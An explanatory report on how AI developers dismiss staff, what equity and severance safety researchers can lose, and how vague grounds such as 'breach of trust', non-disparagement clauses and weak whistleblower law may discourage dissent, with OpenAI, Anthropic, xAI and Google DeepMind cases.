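# Dismissal terms at AI developers and the protection of safety staff who dissent or report dangers

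## How employment ends at AI developers, and what safety staff can lose

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to study how those systems could cause harm. These safety staff test models before release, monitor their behaviour, investigate incidents and help write the rules the company promises to follow. Part of their job is to report problems to people who would rather release a product. They can be dismissed, sometimes on open-ended grounds such as a breach of trust, a lack of integrity or a failure to meet company standards. These grounds are discretionary, because their wording leaves the employer to judge whether the employee's conduct fits them. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust".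 The researchers say the reason was their safety work, while the company says it was mishandled information.

How much a discretionary ground matters depends on which country's law applies and on how the company pays its staff.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, where employment with no fixed term is presumed to be "at will". Under the standard account of this rule, in the Supreme Court of California's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000), either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, and the employer need not follow any procedure beyond giving notice. The same presumption is usual across the United States. Under that rule alone, a company may lawfully dismiss a researcher for arguing against a product launch.

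The first exception to the at-will rule is contract. John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering group, for more than twenty years when it closed his six-person unit and laid him off. He argued that his long service, raises and good reviews amounted to an unwritten promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The court disagreed. It also held that the duty of good faith, which the law reads into every contract, could not create job security that the parties had never agreed to. But it found evidence that Bechtel's written personnel policies placed enforceable limits on how the company could dismiss people, even though one of those policies said it could dismiss employees at its option. A developer's handbook can therefore bind the developer despite an at-will disclaimer, but only to the extent that its wording provides.

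Judges created a second exception, which forbids dismissals that violate public policy. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count 44 states that recognize it. Lawyers differ on how much it helps someone who warns of a danger. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, says whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety or law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required the employee to identify a specific breach of a statute, so an employee can't safely assume the broader reading. Legislatures have added further exceptions, including laws that ban discrimination or protect particular kinds of report.

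Retaliation is dismissal or other harm that an employer imposes because someone dissented or made a report. In the United States it is unlawful only where one of these exceptions covers what the person did. Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so disputes tend to be about whether the stated reason for dismissal is a pretext, meaning that it is not the real one. Guz claimed that the downturn in workload cited in Bechtel's letter to him was a pretext, and that the company really wanted to shed weak performers without giving them the warnings its own policy required. The court answered that Bechtel was free to close the unit even if dissatisfaction with the unit's performance had played a part. A false reason doesn't by itself make an at-will dismissal unlawful, but it matters when the true reason is one that a law or a contract forbids.

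### The British contrast: a fair reason

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where an employer facing an unfair dismissal claim must instead justify the dismissal. Under section 98 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, it must show its main reason for the dismissal and that the reason is of a permitted kind. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists the permitted kinds as conduct, capability, redundancy, a legal bar on doing the job, and "some other substantial reason", a residual category that can cover, for example, a client's refusal to work with the employee. Brightmine's *What does dismissal for "some other substantial reason" mean?* explains that the employer must also have acted reasonably in dismissing for that reason. An employer that had lost trust in a researcher would probably argue either misconduct or the residual category.

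Employees have needed two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, although protection against discrimination and certain "automatically unfair" dismissals starts on the first day. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal, this requirement is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027, as is the period needed to request written reasons for dismissal. The cap on compensation, now the lower of £123,543 and a year's gross pay, will end.

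The cap has hardly mattered for most employees, since the median award in 2023/24 was £6,746, but it matters more for AI researchers with large pay packages. The law firm Covington (2026) expects recently hired, highly paid executives to be able to bring multi-million-dollar claims under the new rules, even if they were dismissed simply for poor performance.

### Why the wording matters where no reason is required

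Even when an American employer needs no reason to dismiss someone, the contractual grounds for dismissal matter, mainly because of money. Under many employment contracts and equity plans, an employee dismissed for "cause", as the document defines it, loses money or rights they would otherwise keep. The Supreme Court of California noted in Guz's case that employer and employee may define cause for themselves and agree the procedure for establishing it. A definition limited to fraud, theft and serious crime leaves the company little room to claim cause, but one that includes breach of trust "as determined by the company" lets the company itself decide whether it has to pay.

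The stated ground is also the employer's likely defence if the case reaches court. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, advice for employers from California's chamber of commerce, answers yes but warns that at-will status alone offers no protection against most wrongful termination suits or retaliation charges. An employer accused of retaliation therefore needs another explanation for the dismissal. The obvious one is the ground it gave at the time, and changing that explanation later will look bad.

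Colleagues also pay attention to how a dismissal is worded. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the three, in which she argued that remaining staff would take the dismissals as a warning against raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI denies that safety concerns had anything to do with the dismissals. But when employees cannot tell what conduct a ground for dismissal covers, cautious ones will interpret it broadly.

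### Vesting, share sales and forfeiture

AI developers pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to receive them. Equity usually vests, which means that employees earn it in instalments by staying employed. A common schedule lasts four years and has a one-year "cliff", so nothing vests until the employee has worked for a year. A quarter vests then, and the rest vests monthly. An employee who leaves normally forfeits any unvested equity. Some private companies add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, before the employee receives any shares.

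Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no public market and the company's rules usually restrict private sales. Staff therefore depend on occasional sales that the company organises, in which approved investors buy shares at a set price. The company decides who may take part and how much they may sell. It may also hold a repurchase right, which lets it buy back a former employee's shares. If it pays the current value, the former employee receives cash but gives up any further gain, and if it pays only what they first paid, they can lose nearly all of the shares' value.

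A stock market listing weakens this hold, because shareholders can then sell on an exchange, usually after a waiting period. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on Nasdaq on 26 October 2026, but the registration had not yet taken effect on that date (Anthropic, 2026).

A hypothetical case shows how much money can depend on whether a dismissal is for cause. A researcher joins a private developer and receives a free grant of 4,800 shares on the four-year schedule just described. The shares are worth $500 each and carry no second condition. Her contract promises $100,000 in severance if the company dismisses her without cause. The company dismisses her after exactly 18 months, when 1,800 shares have vested (1,200 at the cliff and 100 in each of the next six months) and 3,000 have not. The table shows the result if she is dismissed without cause, and then with cause under two different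 equity plans.

| | Without cause | For cause, plan leaves vested shares alone | For cause, plan forfeits vested shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,800 vested shares | Keeps $900,000 | Keeps $900,000 | Loses $900,000 |
| 3,000 unvested shares | Loses $1.5 million | Loses $1.5 million | Loses $1.5 million |
| Severance | Receives $100,000 | Receives nothing | Receives nothing |
| Total kept | $1 million | $900,000 | Nothing |

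The largest single loss, the $1.5 million in unvested shares, follows any dismissal, so an at-will employer has considerable leverage even without a finding of cause. A finding of cause adds a loss of $100,000 under the milder plan terms or $1 million under the harsher ones. Timing also matters, because if the company had dismissed her in month eleven, she would have had no vested shares.

The $900,000 is a paper value, and the company may still control when she can turn it into cash. If it buys her shares back at $500 and the price later reaches $1,500, she misses a further $1.8 million. Companies can also attach conditions when an employee leaves. Severance commonly requires a general release, an agreement to give up legal claims against the employer. In 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to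 criticise the company, to keep the right to sell vested equity worth millions. OpenAI has since said it will not enforce those terms.

If the same researcher worked in London and had 18 months' service, she could claim ordinary unfair dismissal only if her employment ended on or after 1 January 2027, under the rules in the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*.

### Four kinds of speaking up

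People who argue publicly about these cases tend to call almost any friction between safety staff and management "whistleblowing". Suppose a researcher's tests show that a model gives effective help in making a biological weapon after a little effort to get round its safeguards, and the company plans to release it anyway. She could respond in several ways, which carry different risks.

She could argue against the release in the meeting where managers discuss it. Such internal dissent, meaning open disagreement with a decision, is ordinary work for someone in her position. It can fall outside whistleblower law because it need not allege any wrongdoing.

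She could make an internal report, telling a manager, a compliance officer or a board committee that the company is breaking a rule or creating a danger. She may be repeating what she said in the meeting, but now somebody has received a specific concern and may have to answer it. If she raised it only in conversation, it can be hard to show later that she made a report.

She could go to a regulator or another government body, or she could tell outsiders, such as a journalist, a researcher at another company or the public. Wilson and colleagues put everyone outside the company and the relevant government bodies in this last group. Legal protection is generally weakest for disclosures to this group, and the employer's objection to them is strongest. When current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024 asking for a "right to warn" the public, Joshua Achiam,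 a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on everyone trusting colleagues to keep confidences, TIME reported. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could help bad actors copy a dangerous capability.

Outside evaluators are hard to place in this scheme. METR, a nonprofit that examines AI developers' systems and incidents, is neither the employer nor a government body, so talking to its staff would count as disclosure to an outsider. Yet a developer may assign an employee to do so. Whether the conversation is assigned work or a leak then depends on what the employer has permitted and what information the employee shares. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic has told its employees to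 share information with METR staff but has excluded some categories, including the architecture of its models. An employee could reveal excluded information during a technical discussion that the company had asked for. Whether she did anything wrong would depend a good deal on how clearly the company had explained the exclusions beforehand.

### Risks that break no law

The biological weapon example comes from LawAI, which uses it to show a gap in California's general whistleblower statute. That statute protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation. If no law prohibits the company from releasing the model, the researcher has no violation to report, however serious the danger. California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that fills part of the gap.

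Safety staff run into this problem more than most employees do. An accountant who finds false invoices has found something illegal. A safety researcher often finds that a model has gained a new ability, that a test is too weak to detect one, or that the company is about to lose a way of monitoring its systems. Legislators may never have considered these situations, and often the company set the relevant limit itself and can change it. Few outsiders are in a position to notice, and Wilson and colleagues point to a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, told TIME that existing whistleblower protections didn't apply because "there are no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff".

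Some employees have tried another way to present a safety concern as a legal violation. In July 2024, OpenAI staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to Wilson and colleagues, the staff argued in part that a company that breaks its public safety commitments has misled its investors, which is illegal. This argument would give employees no violation to report if their company had made no safety commitments, because it would not have misled investors about them.

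## How a vague ground for dismissal can discourage dissent

Critics of discretionary grounds for dismissal argue that such grounds discourage dissent even if the company rarely uses them. They begin by arguing that these grounds are harder to contest than a specific accusation. A researcher accused of copying model files to her own laptop can contest the charge because somebody can check the logs. There is much less to check if the company says it no longer trusts her, because the claim is about her managers' state of mind, and she would have to show that they don't mean what they say.

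Dismissing a critic is risky even for an at-will employer. The critic may sue for retaliation, colleagues may resign, and board members or journalists may ask questions. A specific accusation makes all of this worse if it turns out to be false. A vague one is less risky because it is harder to disprove, although a judge or jury may distrust a reason that nobody can check.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies. Its statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), does not describe the conduct, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

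### Keeping away from the line

Staff who cannot tell what a ground for dismissal covers have a reason to avoid anything that might fall under it. Economists who study uncertain legal standards call this over-compliance. If a little extra caution noticeably reduces the chance of a heavy penalty, people will be more cautious than the law requires.

Suppose a researcher is preparing for a call with METR. Her managers have told her to discuss test results but not the model's internal design. One worrying result makes sense only if she explains something about the design. She could ask for permission or leave the result out, and nobody is likely to dismiss her for leaving it out. If she does, she may withhold a result that the company might have been happy for her to share. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists fear of breaching confidentiality agreements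 among the possible causes of self-censorship when staff talk to outside reviewers.

US labor officials disagree about how cautious employees are. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) protects employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 it adopted a new test for workplace rules because, according to its *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*, the previous test had let employers adopt overbroad rules that discourage employees from using this right. The National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Previews New Work Rules Standard* (2026) explains that a rule is now presumptively unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to discourage them, whatever the employer intended. To justify the rule, the employer must show that it serves a substantial business interest and that no narrower rule would do.

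In September 2026 the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked it to overrule that test. Quoting a former Board member, she argued that the test assumes an employee who is predisposed to find threats in ordinary rules. She wants the Board to assume instead an employee who interprets rules in light of "the everydayness of his job". Her objection also applies to the argument that a vague ground for dismissal discourages dissent. An employee who works with the same managers every day knows a good deal about what they tolerate and may not fear a vague phrase in a handbook.

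When a company dismisses a critic and says only that trust broke down, her colleagues may become less willing to dissent. If the company had said she sent a design document to a friend, they would know not to do the same. Without an explanation, those who suspect retaliation conclude that criticism is dangerous, and those who believe the company still don't know what conduct to avoid. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that speech would be chilled no matter what had happened. Fear of retaliation was a demotivating factor for whistleblowers in over 40% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026).

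### A simple model of the decision

A small model shows how these effects combine. An employee speaks up if

V > p(L − rR)

Here V is the value she places on speaking, meaning the most she would pay to have her concern heard. Speaking raises her chance of dismissal by p, and L is what she loses if the company dismisses her. She then has a chance r of winning a legal claim, which would recover a sum R. Her average net loss after dismissal is therefore L − rR, and the expected cost of speaking is p(L − rR).

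These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company. If dismissal would cost her $2 million (L) and she would have a 20% chance (r) of recovering $1 million (R), her average recovery is $200,000 and her net loss is $1.8 million. Speaking then has an expected cost of $90,000 if it adds 5 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, and $270,000 if it adds 15. The table also covers the cases where she has no chance of recovery or is certain to recover the $1 million.

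| Added chance of dismissal | No chance of recovery | 20% chance of recovery | Certain recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $100,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | $300,000 | $270,000 | $150,000 |

When p rises from 5% to 15% in the middle column, people who value speaking up at between $90,000 and $270,000 fall silent. A researcher who is convinced that a release could kill people probably values speaking up at more than that, but one who only suspects that a test is too weak may not. Small, early and uncertain concerns are therefore likely to go unreported first, and those are often the ones managers could have dealt with most easily.

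A vague ground for dismissal may raise p, because the employee can't tell what she can safely say or do. The p that matters is her own estimate, even if it is wrong. A vague ground may also lower r, because she will find it harder to prove that the stated reason is a pretext. It raises L if her equity plan treats a breach of trust as cause and takes away vested shares. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, argues that the fear of losing equity stops employees from telling the US government about dangerous activities.

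With these numbers, p, the added risk of dismissal, has by far the largest effect. Someone who faces a 15% added risk and is certain of recovery has a higher expected loss than someone who faces a 5% risk with no chance of recovery. Better legal remedies would help the first person less than a credible assurance that speaking up is safe.

The model understates the deterrents to speaking up. It treats a 5% risk of losing $1.8 million as equivalent to paying $90,000, but an employee whose wealth is mostly in her employer's shares would probably pay more than that to avoid the risk. It also omits legal fees, damage to her career, and punishments short of dismissal, such as losing access to a project. For an employee on a work visa, dismissal may also threaten her right to stay in the country.

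Other omitted factors weaken the deterrent to dissent. Unvested equity is largely pay for future work, so a dismissed employee who quickly finds a similar job loses less than its face value. Some managers also promote people who bring them bad news.

The model also treats V as fixed, but V depends on whether anyone is likely to listen and on what colleagues think. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites research finding that people are more prone to dishonesty as a group when they share the rewards, and a product release that raises the value of everyone's shares could be such a reward. Employees also have choices besides speaking up and staying silent. An employee who is afraid to object in a meeting might write anonymously to a journalist, though the company would much prefer that she object internally. She might also find allies, and a company would find it hard to dismiss a large number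 of people. Jasmine Wang, another of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

### The employer's case for discretion

Employers can reply that nobody could list every kind of misconduct in advance. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and others developed, practically all contracts leave some situations unaddressed, because the parties can't foresee everything, can't describe precisely all that they do foresee, and can't always prove to a court what happened. Somebody has to decide what to do in these gaps, and the employer is a natural choice because it owns the systems and bears much of the loss if an employee damages or leaks them. The gaps are unusually wide at AI developers because the work changes so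 quickly. A list of offences drafted a few years ago might not have mentioned an employee who carelessly gives an AI agent access to outside systems.

Under the same theory, however, whoever controls the gaps in a contract can use them to take advantage of the other side, which will expect this and invest less in the relationship. A safety researcher, for example, might decide against spending six months on a problem that her managers would prefer not to hear about.

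A criminal case shows what employers are worried about. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers. These are allegations, and the announcement reports no conviction. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

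A ground limited to stealing those things would therefore have missed the alleged conduct, and one that required a conviction would have made the company wait for a trial. The complaint also alleges that the engineer looked up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and that he was near the conference room nearly a dozen times in a month. A company could hardly ban looking up a meeting room, so it needs some way to respond to a suspicious pattern of ordinary acts. But the case supports an open-ended clause less than it first appears to, because a one-line ban on covert recording would have covered the central allegation.

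People can also use precise rules to work out how to evade them. If a policy prohibits emailing design documents to outsiders, an employee can describe the design over the phone. If it prohibits describing the design, she can confirm an outsider's guesses. An employer that can dismiss staff for breach of trust doesn't have to amend its policy to cover each new method.

The stakes make employers less willing to accept such gaps. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A design is even easier to take because a researcher can memorize it. The Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times described the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. A company cannot recover a secret once a rival has learned it, so its security staff will want to act on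 reasonable suspicion. They will sometimes be wrong, and an employer might argue that wrongly dismissing one person does less harm than a leak. This comparison is fair only if it includes the warnings that other staff will then keep to themselves.

Discretion can also benefit employees. OpenAI said in its statement on the three researchers that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which it could not be if every unauthorised disclosure had to lead to dismissal. Employers also have legitimate reasons to say little about a dismissal, since a full explanation might reveal the information the company wanted to protect or embarrass the person who has left. An employer that abuses its discretion will also find it harder to hire safety researchers if the abuse becomes known.

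### When a rule works better than a standard

Legal scholars have studied the same trade-off in the design of laws. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides afterwards what it required. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires.

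A rule is usually worth writing when the same question comes up often, because the company drafts it once and many employees can rely on it. What employees may share with outside evaluators is becoming such a question. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may therefore have to decide several times a week what they can share.

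A standard works better than a specific rule for conduct that is rare, varied and obviously wrong, such as bugging a conference room. It can also draw on what employees know and the drafter doesn't. For example, a researcher may realise that a harmless-looking graph would let a rival infer how a model works. A duty to use good judgement requires her to act on this, while a list of prohibited documents might omit the graph.

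Kaplow separated the question of when a law's content is set from the question of how detailed the law should be. A rule can be long and full of exceptions. A developer that finds a flat ban on discussing architecture too crude can therefore write a more detailed rule instead of relying on "breach of trust".

His analysis concerns laws, which judges apply. A judge normally has no stake in the outcome and gives reasons that the next person can read, so a legal standard tends to become clearer with use. But a company that dismisses someone for a breach of trust is a party to the dispute, and if it doesn't explain the decision, its staff learn nothing more about the standard.

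Judges have disagreed about how much warning an open-ended ground for dismissal gives employees. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that let the government remove established federal employees only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The Court held that this wording was not overbroad and gave employees enough notice that their speech could lead to discipline. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by two colleagues, dissented and would have held the statute unconstitutionally vague and overbroad as a regulation of employees' speech. The constitutional right at issue restricts the government, not private employers, so an AI developer's staff could not use it against a similar clause.

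### What a vague clause adds to at-will employment

An at-will employer can already dismiss a critic without grounds, so a vague clause can silence staff only if it adds to that power.

A vague ground for dismissal can increase the money an employee risks by speaking. If the hypothetical researcher is dismissed without cause after 18 months, L is $1.4 million (her unvested shares, less severance). If she is dismissed with cause, L is $1.5 million under the plan that leaves vested shares alone and $2.4 million under the plan that forfeits them. With p still at 5%, r at 0.2 and R at $1 million, the expected cost of speaking is $60,000 without cause, $65,000 with cause under the milder plan and $110,000 with cause under the harsher one. The clause therefore has little direct financial effect unless the company can use it to take her vested shares.

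The clause could also weaken her legal position. If it reduced her chance of recovery from 20% to nothing, the cost under the milder plan would rise from $65,000 to $75,000. But if no law protected what she said, her chance of recovery was already close to zero, and the clause can't lower it much.

The remaining term, p, is the added risk of dismissal that comes from dissenting. For a vague clause to raise p, staff would have to believe that managers are more willing to dismiss a critic when they can cite a breach of trust than when they must give some other reason or none. This is plausible, because managers have to justify themselves to boards, colleagues and the press, and citing a breach of trust casts suspicion on the person who has left. Staff would also have to believe that critics are more likely than others to be dismissed. If dismissals seemed random, staying silent would offer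 no protection, and p would be close to zero however vague the clause was.

For a vague ground for dismissal to discourage dissent, enough people would also have to think that speaking out isn't worth the risk. The three OpenAI researchers evidently thought it was. While still employed there, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni, the third of them, had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Their contracts, whatever they contained, had not kept them quiet. Their dismissals may still silence colleagues who have more to lose or feel less strongly, but deleting "breach of trust" from every contract at OpenAI probably wouldn't reassure those colleagues, because they would still have seen the same three people leave.

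## What AI developers' contracts and policies say

AI developers rarely publish their employment contracts, so outsiders know only some of the terms. The companies released some documents themselves or filed them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Former employees or journalists revealed others, usually during a dispute.

| Text | How it became public |
| --- | --- |
| Google's and Meta's codes of conduct | The companies publish them |
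| xAI's equity plans | Its parent company, SpaceX, filed them with the SEC |
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | OpenAI published it |
| Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | Anthropic published it |
| OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 | A former employee spoke out, and the news site Vox obtained documents |
| Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism in UK contracts | A former employee posted it, and the Washington Post reviewed a contract |

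### Grounds for dismissal

Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, requires every listed company to publish a code of conduct covering all its employees. In its code, Google asks staff to meet the highest possible standards of ethical business conduct, and warns that failing to follow the code can lead to dismissal. A manager could cite this general wording to dismiss someone for falling short of company standards, although most of the code is more specific, covering matters such as conflicts of interest and confidential information. Anthropic also plans to list on Nasdaq, and would then have to publish its own code.

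The definition of cause in an equity plan can affect whether someone keeps their vested shares, while a code of conduct mainly affects whether they keep their job. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026), which registers shares for employees, lists the company's own equity plans alongside those of xAI. Some xAI staff may hold awards under xAI's *Amended and Restated X.AI Corp. 2023 Equity Incentive Plan*, others under xAI Holdings' *X.AI Holdings Corp. 2025 Equity Incentive Plan*, and newer awards may come under SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2026). To know what she could lose, an xAI researcher has to find out which plan governs each of her awards. If the plans define cause differently, the company could dismiss two colleagues for the same act and take shares from only one of them.

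Anthropic's equity terms may soon be easy to look up too. Anthropic registered for a public offering in October 2026, and a company that does so normally has to file the plans under which its executives hold shares, though it can add them in a later amendment.

American technology companies tend to adapt these plans from law firms' standard forms, so their definitions of cause are similar. A typical definition covers crimes and fraud, serious breaches of an agreement with the company, and unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. Many plans leave the final decision to the company. Senior executives often negotiate better terms, such as written notice and thirty days to fix a breach, but other staff usually get the standard definition. The table sorts four kinds of wording by how much protection they give. The wording is illustrative and doesn't come from any particular company.

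| Wording | Who decides | Is intent or harm needed? | Notice or a chance to correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction for a serious crime | A court | Usually intent | A trial comes first |
| Serious breach of contract that continues 30 days after written notice | The company, subject to review by a court | The breach must be serious | Yes |
| Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information | The company, subject to review by a court | Often neither | Rarely |
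| Breach of trust, as determined by the company in its sole discretion | The company, with little review | Neither | No |

The wording about confidential information probably matters most to safety staff, because almost everything they work with is confidential. A researcher who accidentally tells an outsider too much has made an unauthorised disclosure, even if the outsider never repeats it. If her equity plan treats any such disclosure as cause for dismissal and lets the company take back vested shares on that ground, she could lose them over a harmless mistake.

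OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains how staff can report problems, and it includes a fairly detailed account of what the company regards as misconduct. It defines misconduct broadly, as conduct that violates the law or any company policy or that endangers health and safety at work, and gives examples of what staff should report. For detailed expectations, it refers staff to OpenAI's employee handbooks and a document called the Behavior Spec, but does not reproduce either.

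OpenAI's examples of misconduct include breaking an internal AI safety policy only if the employee did so intentionally. They also include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and "mishandling restricted data", without mentioning intent or harm. Going by the examples, a researcher who skipped a required safety test by mistake would not have committed misconduct, but one who accidentally revealed a design detail on a call with an outside evaluator would have. Using communication channels that the company has not approved is also on the list, regardless of what the employee said on them.

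The policy's examples don't include breach of trust or lack of integrity, although OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive. The policy therefore doesn't show whether "breach of trust", the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing three safety researchers, is a separate ground for dismissal or a summary of something more specific, such as an unauthorised disclosure.

OpenAI itself decides whether someone has committed misconduct. After a report, it checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, typically compliance, employee relations or security. An investigator from that team gathers documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with human resources, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with a manager. OpenAI commits to a process that is fair to both the accuser and the accused, but not to putting the allegation in writing, letting the accused answer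 the findings or giving a warning before dismissal. Even if OpenAI never told Korbak what he had said wrong, as he claims, it would be hard to show that the company had broken this policy, because the only relevant commitment is the general one to fairness.

### OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024

OpenAI's best-known contract terms applied to people who had already decided to leave. The company paid staff partly in units, which entitled them to a share of its profits and vested much as shares do. According to documents that Vox obtained, departing employees had sixty days to sign a general release or lose their vested units. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that employees who signed could not even mention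 that the agreement existed. If they later broke its terms, they could still lose their units.

Employers usually offer severance in return for a general release, but OpenAI made the release a condition of keeping equity the employee had already earned. In emails that Vox published, a company representative told one employee, who had asked for another week to review the documents, that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A representative told another employee that refusing to sign could affect her equity, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

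Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", he explained, adding that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

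In the model set out earlier, an employee weighs the value she places on speaking against a small chance of a large loss, but Kokotajlo's loss looked close to certain. If he expected OpenAI to carry out its threat, he valued the freedom to criticise it at more than $1.7 million. Few people would give up that much, and a LessWrong post cited by AIWI estimated that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. The agreements barred them from disclosing the terms, which helps to explain why the arrangement stayed secret for so long. AIWI believes that OpenAI had used it since 2017.

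After refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Such an agreement protects information, while a non-disparagement clause also restricts opinions. Someone bound only by confidentiality can call OpenAI reckless, as long as she doesn't reveal the internal evidence that persuaded her.

Vox published its investigation on 17 May 2024. Kelsey Piper, who wrote it, said OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed it to do so. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and approved them. It is not clear from the public record what Altman knew.

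OpenAI formalized its withdrawal in a memo to current and former employees. It wrote that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause also bound the company. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have chosen not to say so.

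If the company never cancelled any units, the threat alone silenced people. Its promise to stop did not change the law, and the legal publication Lawfare observed that OpenAI or any other developer could propose similar terms again.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises a Washington Post report, they alleged, among other things, that the agreements could have led to penalties for staff who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that staff had to give up their right to compensation for whistleblowing. A federal rule forbids companies to obstruct reports to the SEC. The complaint covered employment and nondisclosure agreements as well as severance agreements, so it also concerned current staff.

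After the complaint to the SEC, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had routinely barred employees from ever criticising it. Five senators asked him to confirm that the company would remove any terms it could use to penalise people for raising concerns. AIWI found no public information on whether the SEC acted on the complaint, so the allegations remain untested.

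Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, after people began discussing these terms in public, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

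### Google DeepMind's ban on criticism for life

Google DeepMind's British staff accepted a similar restriction when they joined, rather than when they left. It became widely known on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures.

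Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

No press account suggests that Google threatened to take anyone's shares, as OpenAI had. A former employee who broke the clause would instead risk a claim for breach of contract. British law already voids such a term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* doubted that Google could enforce the ban, and said that if it couldn't, the clause was there "to basically intimidate people". A clause can intimidate people even if nobody intended it to, because few will hire a lawyer to find out whether they may post a criticism online.

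On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently updated its terms for new hires to remove the part that applied after employment. Google maintains that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

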